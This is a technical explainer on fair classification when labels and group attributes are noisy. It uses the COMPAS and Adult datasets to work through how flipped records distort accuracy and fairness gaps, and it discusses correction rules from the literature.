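# Fair classification from noisy reference decisions: what flipped labels and group attributes do, and how to measure it

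## What does it mean to learn from noisy reference decisions?

Fair classification is the branch of machine learning that studies how classifiers' decisions affect different groups, such as men and women. A classifier is a program that takes a person's features and returns a yes/no decision, such as whether to grant a loan or release someone before trial. It learns to do this from past cases. Ideally each case comes with the correct answer, but often the data include only what somebody decided at the time, and people make mistakes. *Reference decisions*, also known as demonstrations, are yes/no decisions by a human or an existing method that are used to train a classifier. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) assumes that human decisions of this kind "reflect desired performance-fairness trade-offs, but are often noisy and suboptimal". How much a classifier can learn from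 them depends on what kinds of errors they contain.

### What a record can get wrong

Suppose a county trains a classifier on its past bail decisions. Each defendant's file lists features (age, prior offences, the current charge), the defendant's race, the judge's decision to release or detain, and whether police rearrested the defendant within two years. The records of race, decision and rearrest can all contain errors.

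The new arrest is the outcome label, the record of what happened. The county wants to know who commits new crimes, but nobody observes that directly. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) treats rearrest as a noisy version of reoffence. Clerical mistakes add more noise. The news organisation ProPublica, which built the best-known file of this kind for Broward County, Florida, matched court records to defendants by name and date of birth. It found an error rate of 3.75% in a random sample of 400 cases (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*).

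The group attribute is race, which ProPublica took from the sheriff's office's classification. In US mortgage lending, lenders ask applicants for their ethnicity, race and sex. When an applicant declines to answer, rules from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, require the lender to record the information as far as possible from visual observation or surname. The CFPB's reporting instructions treat an application by video as one made in person, so the lender can fill in the missing information from how the applicant looks on screen.

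The decision itself can also be wrong, because a judge with a perfect file can still detain someone who would have committed no crime. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that judges seem to respond to noise as if it were signal.

A wrong reference decision gives the learner a bad example to copy, but an analyst with correct labels and groups can still measure how bad the decision was. A wrong label or group also distorts that measurement. In lending, outcomes can also be missing, because rejected applicants never get the chance to repay. Methods for flipped labels do not fill in these missing outcomes.

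### Decisions, rates and gaps

Let y be a person's true label (1 for positive, 0 for negative), a their group and ŷ the decision. In the Broward County data, used here as an example, "positive" means a new arrest within two years. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of higher risk.

| Group and outcome | Lower risk (ŷ = 0) | Higher risk (ŷ = 1) | Total |
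|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest (y = 0) | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest (y = 1) | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest (y = 0) | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest (y = 1) | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive. It is 51.4% for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39.4% for white defendants (966 of 2,454). Accuracy, the share of decisions that match the label, is 63.8% for Black defendants and 67.0% for white defendants. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a positive true label who receive a positive decision, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the same share among people with a negative true label.

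Four fairness measures compare the groups. Each gap below is the absolute difference, in percentage points.

| Measure | What it compares | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of positive decisions | 58.8% | 34.8% | 24.0 |
| Equal opportunity | TPR | 72.0% | 52.3% | 19.7 |
| Equalised odds | TPR and FPR; the larger difference counts | 72.0% and 44.8% | 52.3% and 23.5% | 21.4 |
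| Predictive rate parity | Share of true positives among people with the same decision; the larger difference counts | 63.0% (higher risk) and 35.0% (lower risk) | 59.1% and 28.8% | 6.1 |

ProPublica looked at the error rates and concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, pointed to the similar predictive values, 63% and 59%, and defended it. Both readings of the table are correct, and a line of algebra shows why they collide. If p is the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of true positives among positive decisions, then

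FPR = TPR × p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Two groups with the same TPR and PPV but different base rates must have different false positive rates, unless the classifier makes no false positives. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) showed how a tool that satisfies predictive parity can produce disparate impact in this way. Anything that distorts a group's recorded base rate will also distort some of these measures.

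The equal opportunity gap also depends on which outcome is coded as positive. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) uses the same 6,150 people but codes *not* reoffending as positive, so a positive decision favors the defendant. This changes the equal opportunity gap to 21.4 points, because it now compares what were the false positive rates. The other three gaps stay the same.

### Adult and COMPAS

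*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) calls Adult and COMPAS the two most popular datasets in research on algorithmic fairness. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) still tests on both, using 45,222 people from Adult and 6,172 from COMPAS, the same numbers as in Memarrast and colleagues.

The Adult dataset comes from the March 1994 Current Population Survey, a US government survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Men make up 68% of it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) report in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that 31.25% of the men and 11.36% of the women earn over $50,000, or 24.8% overall. These figures are for the 45,222 people left after researchers drop the 7% of records with missing values. For the full file of 48,842, *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data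 Re-weighting* (2023) reports 9,918 high earners among 32,650 men and 1,769 among 16,192 women, or 30.4% and 10.9%. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) starts from these slightly lower rates, so figures for Adult in two papers may not describe the same people.

The base rates of the cleaned file give two points of comparison. A classifier that always answers "no" is right 75.2% of the time and has a demographic parity gap of zero, while one that reproduces every true label has a gap of 19.9 points. Features such as occupation and marital status help predict gender. Ceccon and colleagues trained a model to predict it from the other columns and measured an AUC of 0.93, meaning that the model ranks a random man and a random woman in the right order 93% of the time. The AUC for race in COMPAS was 0.69. A learner on Adult can therefore treat men and women differently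 even without the gender column.

COMPAS comes in several sizes. ProPublica's confusion tables cover 7,214 defendants of all races, its regression sample has 6,172, and the 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants in that sample make up the 5,278 that many fairness papers use. In this last version 60.91% of white and 47.69% of Black defendants have no new arrest on record, by the count of Ceccon and colleagues. (Their table gives 60% as the white share of the data, but ProPublica's counts show that this is the Black share.)

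The COMPAS file has a sample selection error that involves no flipped labels. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended. The two-year file therefore includes 998 too many reoffenders, about 40% more than it should, and its reoffence rate is 45.1% instead of the 36.2% that a consistent cutoff gives. The higher base rate changes the predictive values, as the formula above implies, but hardly changes the true and false positive rates.

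Experiments with artificial noise usually treat a dataset's labels as the truth and flip some of them. This convention is workable for Adult but much weaker for COMPAS, whose "clean" labels are already noisy. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, notes clerical errors and mismatches in the COMPAS data and calls it an imperfect proxy for the criminal patterns it should summarise. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts objections to COMPAS from Bao and colleagues, including mismeasured race and the lack of any reliable ground truth, and keeps its COMPAS results only as a technical comparison with earlier work.

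### Kinds of noise

The flip rate ε is the probability that the record shows the opposite of the truth: ε_y for the label and ε_a for the group attribute. Fogliato and colleagues write the flip rate for labels as a function,

γ(x, a, y) = P(recorded label = 1 − y, given features x, group a and true label y),

and the common kinds of noise differ only in which of the three arguments matter.

If γ depends on none of them, the noise is uniform, and every label flips with the same probability. If γ depends on y alone, positives and negatives flip at different rates. Arrest records have this kind of noise when police miss many crimes but seldom arrest the innocent. Fogliato and colleagues simplify their analysis by assuming there are no false arrests, which they admit is implausible.

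Noise is group-dependent when γ changes with a. Survey evidence cited by Fogliato and colleagues suggests that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses national survey data to estimate the crimes behind the arrests, dividing each group's arrests by its arrest rate. It warns that comparing people with equal arrest histories can make a risk tool look less biased than it is, since equal histories may hide unequal offending. Experiments usually simulate group-dependent noise with the one-sided flip of Ceccon and colleagues, who change a fraction f of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and leave other groups' labels unchanged.

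Lastly, γ may depend on x, so the risk of a wrong label varies with a person's features. Neighbourhood is the standard example. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that living in a heavily policed area correctly predicts rearrest but wrongly suggests a higher risk of crime. This kind of noise is the hardest to handle because the errors depend on the same features the classifier learns from.

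Group attributes can be wrong in the same ways. A typing error can affect anyone's record, but guessing a person's group from their surname fails more often for some families than for others.

The contamination rate c₁ is the share of recorded positives who are truly negative, and c₀ is the share of recorded negatives who are truly positive. Neither is the same as a flip rate. If 20% of the labels of 1,000 people from Adult are flipped uniformly, about 50 of the 248 high earners are recorded as low earners, and about 150 of the 752 others are recorded as high earners. The record then has 349 positives (calculated before rounding), of which 150 are false, so c₁ is 43%, while c₀ is only about 8%. For the group attribute, d₁ is the share of people recorded in group 1 who belong to group 0, and d₀ is the reverse.

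Random noise means label flips that are equally likely for everyone. Bias means errors that tend in one direction for a particular group. Uniform flips are therefore random noise, while group-dependent flips are biased, even if the affected individuals within the group are chosen at random. The terms have a related meaning in research on human judgement, where Mullainathan and a co-author use "noise" for differences between judges and from day to day, and distinguish it from systematic mistakes.

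The gaps in COMPAS error rates would remain even if the racial difference in recorded reoffending came entirely from white reoffenders escaping arrest more often. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by assuming that an extra 12% of white defendants had reoffended without arrest, which makes the true reoffending rates equal across races. They then computed how far the error rates could move, whoever those hidden reoffenders were. Applied to the counts in the confusion table, their bounds put the white false positive rate between about 5% and 29%, against 45% for Black defendants, and the white true positive rate between about 40% and 63%, against 72%. No choice of which defendants were the hidden reoffenders closes either gap, and most choices widen them. The calculation takes the labels of Black defendants as correct, so it tests one explanation and does not estimate the true gaps.

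### Four senses of "recover"

To say that a learner recovers something from flawed decisions can mean four different things, and a method may achieve one and miss another.

*Accuracy on true labels* is the most familiar goal. The learner trains on recorded labels, but its decisions should match the true ones. Checking this requires a test set with clean labels.

*True parity between groups* means that a fairness gap is small when computed from the facts rather than the noisy record. Computing the demographic parity gap this way requires only correct group attributes, since the measure doesn't use labels. The other three measures also require correct labels.

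*The intended trade-off* is the balance the decision-maker was aiming for. One can represent it as the weights in a sum, such as prediction error plus one weight times the demographic parity gap plus another weight times the equalised odds gap. Recovering the trade-off then means finding these weights. Clean labels and groups are not enough for that, because different weights can lead to the same decisions, and errors make the weights even harder to identify. A more direct method is preference elicitation, which asks the decision-maker to choose between pairs of outcomes.

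*Doing better than the reference decisions* is the least demanding goal. Memarrast and colleagues call a classifier γ-superhuman (this γ is unrelated to the noise function) if, with probability at least γ, it does no worse than a reference decision on every chosen measure of error and unfairness at once. If γ = 0.9 and the four measures are error, demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive rate parity, the classifier must match or beat at least nine in ten reference decisions on all four. The definition scores both the classifier and the reference decisions against true labels and true groups, so testing even this goal requires clean data.

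Success in one sense of learning does not guarantee success in another. On Adult, a classifier that reproduces every true label has perfect accuracy but fails demographic parity by 19.9 points, while one that refuses everyone achieves demographic parity with an error of 24.8%. Neither result reveals what trade-off anyone intended. Flips in the data make the true labels, the true gaps and the intended weights harder to find, but they also tend to make the reference decisions worse and therefore easier to beat. In the Superhuman Fairness experiment, which deliberately flipped labels and group attributes, the share of reference decisions that the learner outperformed rose as the noise grew. A high γ may thus reflect a good learner or a poor reference. Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that if the reference decisions are not well-intentioned, their method could beat them on every fairness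 measure and "still not provide an adequate degree of fairness".

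## What do randomly flipped labels do to accuracy and to measured fairness?

Flipped labels in the test data can distort the measurement of a classifier, even one trained on perfect records, while flipped labels in the training data can change the classifier itself. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) examined the two effects separately in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, first flipping test labels with the model fixed, then flipping training labels with the test set fixed. Measurement is the simpler case, and its algebra also explains much of what happens in training.

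Suppose the label noise is uniform, so every label has the same probability ε < 1/2 of being flipped, and group membership is recorded correctly. At ε = 1/2 the recorded labels carry no information about the true ones, and above 1/2 an analyst could reverse every label to bring the flip rate below 1/2.

### Accuracy shrinks but keeps its order

A decision matches the recorded label in two cases: the decision is right and the label did not flip, or the decision is wrong and the label did flip. If A is the clean accuracy, the first case has probability A(1 − ε) and the second has probability (1 − A)ε. Adding them gives

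noisy accuracy = A(1 − ε) + (1 − A)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)A.

At ε = 0.2, accuracy measured against the noisy record is 0.2 + 0.6A, where A is the true accuracy. A perfect classifier agrees with the record 80% of the time. A classifier with a true accuracy of 85% scores 71%, and one that always answers "no" on Adult falls from 75.2% to 65.1%. Differences in accuracy between classifiers shrink to 60% of their size, but their order stays the same because 1 − 2ε is positive. With unlimited data, an analyst who picks the classifier that best matches the noisy record therefore picks the one that best matches the truth.

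The same holds under a limit on the demographic parity gap. That gap does not depend on the labels, so a limit such as "at most 5 points" allows the same classifiers whether the labels are clean or noisy, and by the identity they rank in the same order.

The identity also applies to individuals. If someone's true label is positive with probability η, their recorded label is positive with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)η. At ε = 0.2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74, 0.1 becomes 0.26, and 0.5 stays the same. A classifier that predicts a positive label when the probability is above one half makes the same decisions from either set of probabilities.

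This protection depends on the flips being uniform. If positives flip with probability ρ₊ and negatives with probability ρ₋, then, as Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed, the classifier that best matches the record says yes only to people whose true probability exceeds

(1/2 − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

If police miss 40% of reoffences and never arrest the innocent, the classifier that looks most accurate on arrest records flags only people whose chance of reoffending is above 0.5/0.6, or 83%. It therefore fails to flag many people who are more likely than not to reoffend.

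Flip rates can also differ between groups. If 30% of women's labels flip and no men's do, a mistake about a woman lowers measured accuracy only 40% as much as a mistake about a man. A classifier that does slightly better on men and much worse on women can then have higher measured accuracy than one that is more accurate overall.

### Error rates mix, and groups mix differently

The true and false positive rates behave less kindly, because each is a share of people with a particular label, and flips change who those people are. The contamination rates c₁ and c₀ describe the resulting mix. Recorded positives who are truly positive receive a yes at the classifier's TPR, and the share c₁ who are not receive one at its FPR. The same reasoning applies to recorded negatives, with c₀ as the misplaced share. So

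noisy TPR = (1 − c₁)TPR + c₁FPR,

noisy FPR = c₀TPR + (1 − c₀)FPR.

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) starts from this mixture of true positives and true negatives. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) gives the formulas for each group.

The contamination rates depend on the base rate p as well as on the flip rate. The record's positives consist of the true positives that did not flip, a share (1 − ε)p of everyone, and the true negatives that did, a share ε(1 − p). Hence

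c₁ = ε(1 − p) / [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)],

c₀ = εp / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)].

When positives are rare, even a small flip rate among the many negatives produces enough false positives to swamp the true ones.

In Adult, about 312 of every 1,000 men earn over $50,000. At ε = 0.2, 250 of them are still recorded as high earners, along with about 137 low earners, so c₁ is 0.355. Only 114 of every 1,000 women are high earners. Of these, 91 are still recorded as such, along with 177 low earners, so c₁ is 0.661, meaning that about two thirds of the women recorded as high earners are actually low earners.

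A classifier with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 8% in both groups satisfies equalised odds exactly. Its TPR on the noisy labels is 0.645 × 60% + 0.355 × 8% = 41.5% for men and 0.339 × 60% + 0.661 × 8% = 25.6% for women. An auditor using the noisy labels would therefore find an equal opportunity gap of 16 points where there is none. This gap appears because the groups have different base rates, even though every person's label is equally likely to be flipped.

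The false gap appears quickly as the flip rate grows, and then recedes.

| Flip rate ε | c₁, men | c₁, women | Noisy TPR, men | Noisy TPR, women | False gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| 5% | 0.104 | 0.291 | 54.6% | 44.9% | 9.7 |
| 10% | 0.196 | 0.464 | 49.8% | 35.9% | 13.9 |
| 20% | 0.355 | 0.661 | 41.5% | 25.6% | 15.9 |
| 30% | 0.485 | 0.770 | 34.8% | 20.0% | 14.8 |
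| 50% | 0.688 | 0.886 | 24.3% | 13.9% | 10.3 |

In the last row the labels carry no information, so the members of each group recorded as positive are a random sample of that group. Each group's noisy TPR is then the share of the group that the classifier labels positive, and the noisy TPR gap equals the classifier's demographic parity gap.

When two groups have the same true TPR and FPR, the false gap equals the difference in c₁ times (TPR − FPR), so better classifiers show larger false gaps. At ε = 0.2, a classifier that reproduced every true label would show a gap of 31 points, while one that decided at random would show none. A classifier could not easily close this gap. If the classifier in the example found every high-earning woman and kept its FPR at 8%, its noisy TPR for women would be 39.2%, still below the men's 41.5%.

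The four fairness measures respond to the flips in different ways. For the same classifier at ε = 0.2:

| Measure | True gap (points) | Gap on noisy labels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Equal opportunity | 0 | 15.9 |
| Equalised odds | 0 | 15.9 |
| Predictive rate parity | 28.3 | 17.0 |

Predictive rate parity follows the same identity as accuracy, because it compares people who received the same decision and flipped labels do not change anyone's decision. If a share PPV of the people with a yes are truly positive, the share recorded as positive is ε + (1 − 2ε)PPV. At ε = 0.2, the gap between groups shrinks to 60% of its true size, so the classifier looks fairer by this measure but less fair by the two error-rate measures.

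Subtracting the second mixing formula from the first gives

noisy TPR − noisy FPR = (1 − c₁ − c₀)(TPR − FPR).

Menon and colleagues used this relation to show that flipping labels does not change how classifiers rank by balanced error, the average of the false positive and false negative rates. They proved the same for AUC, and gave evidence that essentially no other measure keeps the same ranking under every kind of label contamination. But the factor 1 − c₁ − c₀ differs between groups. At ε = 0.2 it is 0.54 for men and 0.31 for women in Adult, so a model with a true AUC of 0.90 in both groups would have a measured AUC of 0.72 for men and 0.62 for women.

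Adebayo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they uniformly flipped up to 30% of test labels in several datasets and tracked calibration error, which measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies. In every dataset the error changed proportionally more for the smallest group than for the largest, and on an income task flipping 10% of the labels changed it by at least 20%. They attribute this to group size, since a few flips have a large effect on a small sample. Differences in base rates could also explain it, and would have an effect even if the groups were the same size. If a model's probabilities are exactly right, uniform flips raise the recorded frequency above the average prediction by ε(1 − 2p), where ε is the flip rate and p is the group's base rate. For Adult at ε = 0.2, the gap is 7.5 percentage points for men and 15.5 for women.

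Errors that fall mainly on one group, rather than at random, can reverse the apparent trend in the gap between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) gives an example from software that outlines objects in pictures. When the researchers raised label corruption from 50% to 75% on a set of celebrity photographs, the gap fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points measured against the corrupted labels but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points measured against the clean labels.

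### When the mixing formulas hold

The formulas require that, among people with the same true label and group, the flips are unrelated to the decision. Random flips meet this condition by construction, but real errors may not, so Fogliato and colleagues could only bound the error rates for white defendants in COMPAS. If the hidden reoffenders in their calculation are a random draw from all white reoffenders, the formulas give a single value for each rate. The white TPR stays at 52.3% and the white FPR falls from 23.5% to 16.3%, which widens the gap to the Black FPR of 44.8% from 21 points to about 29.

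It is easy to get the formulas backwards. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, state as their Lemma 1 that, within each group,

TPR = (1 − ε₊) × noisy TPR + ε₊ × noisy FPR,

where ε₊ is the probability that a true positive flips. This puts the true rate where the noisy one should be. They present the lemma as an extension of a result by Menon and colleagues, whose relation runs from the true rates to the noisy ones.

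The error is in one step of the proof. Wang and colleagues correctly divide the true positives into those recorded as positive and those recorded as negative. They then assume that a person's chance of a positive prediction depends only on the recorded label, reasoning that the classifier learned about the true labels only from the recorded ones. But the classifier also uses each person's features, which are related to the true label. A high earner recorded as a low earner still has a high earner's job and education, so the classifier is still likely to make a positive prediction.

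Lemma 1 fails on a small example. Take 500 true positives and 500 true negatives, a classifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, and a label flip rate of ε = 0.2. The 500 people labeled positive are 400 true positives, of whom 320 receive a yes, and 100 true negatives, of whom 20 do, so the noisy TPR is 340/500 = 0.68. The 500 people labeled negative are 100 true positives, of whom 80 receive a yes, and 400 true negatives, of whom 80 do, so the noisy FPR is 160/500 = 0.32. Lemma 1 then gives a true TPR of 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608, but the true TPR is 0.8.

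The lemma would hold for a classifier that copied the recorded labels, because its decisions would depend only on them. A model that has memorised its training labels comes close to doing this on its training data, but not on new people.

The mistake carries over to two theorems that rest on the lemma. According to Theorem 2, if the flip rates are the same in every group, then equalised odds on the noisy labels guarantees equal true positive rates. Adult provides a counterexample. Suppose that at ε = 0.2 a classifier has a noisy TPR of 30% and a noisy FPR of 10% for both men and women. Solving the mixing formulas for the true rates gives a TPR of 43% for men and 73% for women. Theorem 3 gives the true gap when flip rates differ as the difference between the flip rates times the difference between noisy TPR and noisy FPR. That formula fails for the same reason, since it gives zero in the Adult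 example, where the true gap is 30 points. Wang and colleagues' broader warning that parity on noisy labels can hide a true disparity still holds after the correction, and it applies more widely than they claimed. This analysis does not cover what happens when a learner imposes such a constraint in training.

### The price of finite data

The accuracy identity implies that the best classifier remains the best, but it applies to averages over unlimited data. In a finite sample, the shrunken differences between classifiers are harder to detect because the amount of chance variation is the same.

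Suppose two classifiers have true accuracies of 85% and 84% and disagree about 10% of people. With clean labels, the 1-point difference reaches twice its standard error at about 4,000 test cases. At ε = 0.2 the measured difference shrinks to 0.6 points while the chance variation hardly changes, so the comparison takes about 11,000 cases. At ε = 0.4 it takes about 100,000, more than twice the size of the Adult dataset. The required number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)².

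A learner faces a similar problem when it chooses among many classifiers at once. Natarajan and colleagues proved a limit on how far a classifier trained with a noise-adjusted loss function can fall short of the best one available. The part of this limit due to having limited data includes a term proportional to 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), which for uniform flips is 1.7 at ε = 0.2 and 5 at ε = 0.4. Menon and colleagues found a comparable factor for balanced error, 1/(1 − c₁ − c₀). In Adult at ε = 0.2, this factor is 1.8 for men and 3.2 for women when training on each group separately. These factors describe upper limits on the damage, so a particular learner may do much better. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, the adjusted methods of Natarajan and colleagues were more than 88% accurate.

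A group with fewer people and fewer positives is more sensitive to flipped labels. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped training labels and tested on a fixed test set, flipping just 5% noticeably changed the fairness measures for the smaller groups. They suggest that a model may have trouble learning the pattern in a small group when some of its examples are wrong, whereas a large group still has enough correct ones. Three training methods designed to withstand label noise did not remove the difference. In a test on images where the minority made up 30% of the data, calibration for the majority held up until more than a quarter of the labels were wrong, but calibration for the minority was sensitive even to low rates of wrong labels.

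### The price of a convex loss

More data does not always help, because few learners minimise the number of mistakes directly. Doing so is a hard search problem, so methods such as logistic regression instead minimise a smoother penalty that is convex (its curve never bends downward) and grows with the confidence of a wrong answer. The accuracy identity applies to counts of mistakes but not to these penalties, under which one confident answer with a flipped label can add more to the total penalty than several hesitant mistakes.

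*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) proves that random label flips can make boosting fail. Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules, and the theorem covers versions that choose the weights by minimising a convex penalty. For any such penalty and any flip rate between zero and one half, the paper constructs a tiny dataset that a weighted vote classifies perfectly when the labels are clean. When the labels flip at random, the weights that minimise the penalty misclassify half of the examples. This happens even when the penalty is averaged over every possible flip, so the failure is not due to a small sample. Stopping the training early or limiting the size of the weights does not prevent it.

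The dataset has four examples, all positive, with two features x₁ and x₂ and a number γ that depends on the penalty and the flip rate. For logistic regression at ε = 0.2, γ = 0.05 is small enough. The score is a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, and a positive score means yes.

| Example | x₁ | x₂ | Score after training on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Large margin" | 1 | 0 | 1.64 |
| "Puller" | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
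| "Penalizer" (two copies) | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

A classifier that looks only at x₁ gets all four examples right. With clean labels, logistic regression can keep raising the weight on x₁, which raises every score without increasing the penalty on any example. With noisy labels, a fifth of the copies of the large-margin example are negative, and the penalty on each of them grows with the weight, so the weight stops at about 1.6. At that weight, the other three examples have scores barely above zero, and the learner can reduce the total penalty by putting weight on x₂, which raises the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penalizer's. The weight on x₂ settles at about 2.6, and both penalizers are misclassified.

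(This model has no constant term, and with one it could simply answer yes to everything. Adding a mirror image of each example, with both features and the label reversed, closes that escape and leads to the same weights.)

Long and Servedio blamed the convex penalty. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, instead blamed the restriction to linear classifiers. The example supports them, because a model free to give each point its own score would estimate a probability of 0.8 for every point, matching the record exactly, and would answer yes to all four. Long and Servedio had already noted that the difficulty disappears if the learner may choose any scoring function.

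With logistic regression, the guarantee for accuracy holds if the model can represent the noisy probabilities ε + (1 − 2ε)η, which a linear model generally cannot do. Even if the true probabilities fit a logistic curve perfectly, the noisy ones level off at ε and 1 − ε, while a logistic curve continues towards 0 and 1. Long and Servedio built their example to be as bad as possible, and the size of the effect on real data varies.

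A more flexible model avoids the problem but can more easily learn the flipped labels. Adebayo and colleagues, however, found that heavily overparameterized models were less sensitive to flipped training labels than smaller ones. They suggest that deep networks may be better than linear or tree-based models at learning a function close to the true pattern.

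## What do randomly flipped group attributes do, alone and together with flipped labels?

Flipping group records does not change measured accuracy, because accuracy compares decisions with outcomes regardless of group. A learner that ignores the group column learns the same classifier from clean and noisy groups. But random flips put some women among the recorded men and some men among the recorded women, so the recorded groups are more alike than the real ones. A fairness audit then underestimates the gap between men and women, and a training method that limits the gap stops reducing it too early.

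### How much a gap shrinks

Let r₁ be the share of men who receive a positive decision and r₀ the share of women. Here d₁ is the share of recorded men who are women, and d₀ is the reverse. If the flips are random, the women among the recorded men are a random sample of all women and receive a yes at rate r₀. The recorded groups therefore have the rates

recorded men: (1 − d₁)r₁ + d₁r₀,

recorded women: d₀r₁ + (1 − d₀)r₀,

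and subtracting one from the other gives

recorded gap = (1 − d₁ − d₀) × true gap.

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, proved this identity and drew a practical rule from it. To hold the true gap to a tolerance τ, train on the noisy groups with the tolerance τ(1 − d₁ − d₀). Any fair learning method that accepts a tolerance can then run unchanged. (One line of their main text prints the identity the wrong way round, but the proof in the appendix has it right.)

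In Adult, 680 of every 1,000 people are men. At ε_a = 0.2, the file lists 544 of the men as men and 136 as women, and 256 of the 320 women as women and 64 as men. So d₁ is 64/608 = 0.105, d₀ is 136/392 = 0.347, and the factor is 0.548. The example classifier above, with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 8% in both groups, gives a yes to 24.2% of men and 13.9% of women, a gap of 10.3 points. For the recorded groups, the rates are 23.2% and 17.5%, a gap of 5.7 points.

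| Flip rate ε_a | d₁ | d₀ | Factor | A true gap of 10.3 points appears as | Limit that holds the true gap to 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.024 | 0.101 | 0.875 | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 0.050 | 0.191 | 0.759 | 7.9 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 0.105 | 0.347 | 0.548 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 0.168 | 0.477 | 0.356 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 0.239 | 0.586 | 0.175 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

At a flip rate of 20%, setting the limit at 5 points without correcting for the noise could leave a true gap of 9.1 points. A limit of zero needs no correction because, at least with unlimited data, exact parity between the recorded groups means exact parity between the real ones.

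The factor depends on group sizes as well as the flip rate, and it is much smaller when one group is small. If a minority makes up 5% of the population and 20% of all group records flip, 83% of the people listed in the minority do not belong to it, and the factor falls to 0.16.

Flipped group attributes shrink the TPR and FPR gaps by separate factors. The TPR gap compares high-earning men with high-earning women, and only about 15% of Adult's high earners are women. At a flip rate of 20%, 59% of the high earners listed as women are actually men, and the formula that Lamy and colleagues give for equal opportunity yields a factor of 0.365. The same calculation for low earners, whom the FPR gap compares, yields 0.576. An equalised odds limit therefore needs separate tolerances for TPR and FPR. If the true gaps are 10 points in TPR and 7 in FPR, the gaps measured on the noisy groups are 3.7 and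 4.0 points, so the larger true gap can appear smaller.

Predictive rate parity has no fixed factor because it compares people who received the same decision, and the mix of men and women in that group depends on the classifier. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021) raise this as a limit of the tolerance rule in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, because the rule needs its factor before training starts.

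Some software measures the gap between each group and the whole population instead of between the two groups. In Adult, the gap between women and everyone is 0.68 of the gap between women and men, but in the noisy record it is only 0.608 of the recorded gap between women and men, so the correct factor is 0.49, not 0.548. Lamy and colleagues modified the method they used so that it compared the two groups directly.

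They tested the rule on COMPAS by flipping 15% of race records and training on three random 80–20 splits, then computed the gaps from the true race. With the scaled tolerance, the gap stayed close to the chosen limit, as it did with clean data, and accuracy fell only slightly. With the unscaled tolerance, the gap far exceeded the limit. A third approach, which first tried to repair the wrong records, lost much more accuracy. Three splits are few, but the COMPAS result agrees with the algebra. On Adult, with flip rates from 1% to 48%, all the methods that used noisy groups moved further from the clean result as the noise grew. The rule can also help protect privacy, because an organisation can flip its own records on purpose and publish the flip rate, which lets others correct for the flips without knowing anyone's true group.

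### When the identity fails

The identity holds only if flips are unrelated to everything else once the true group is known. Suppose a clerk fills in blanks by assuming that high earners are men, and so records half of the high-earning women as men and everyone else correctly. Only 18 of every 1,000 records are wrong, yet the share of high earners becomes 33.0% among recorded men and 6.0% among recorded women. The base-rate difference, which random flips can only narrow, widens from 19.9 to 27.0 points.

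The classifier must also make its decisions without using the recorded group, which Lamy and colleagues call a common legal restriction. Otherwise, the noisy groups could overstate the gap instead of understating it. For example, if a classifier gave a yes to everyone recorded as a man and a no to everyone recorded as a woman, the recorded gap would be 100 points, but at a flip rate of 20% the true gap would be 60.

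Methods that adjust a finished classifier often need the group at decision time. A well-known one, from Hardt and co-authors, overrides some decisions at random. It sets the probability of a final yes for each of the four combinations of group and original decision, choosing the values that equalise the TPR and FPR across groups with the lowest error. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) analyses how noisy group attributes affect this method.

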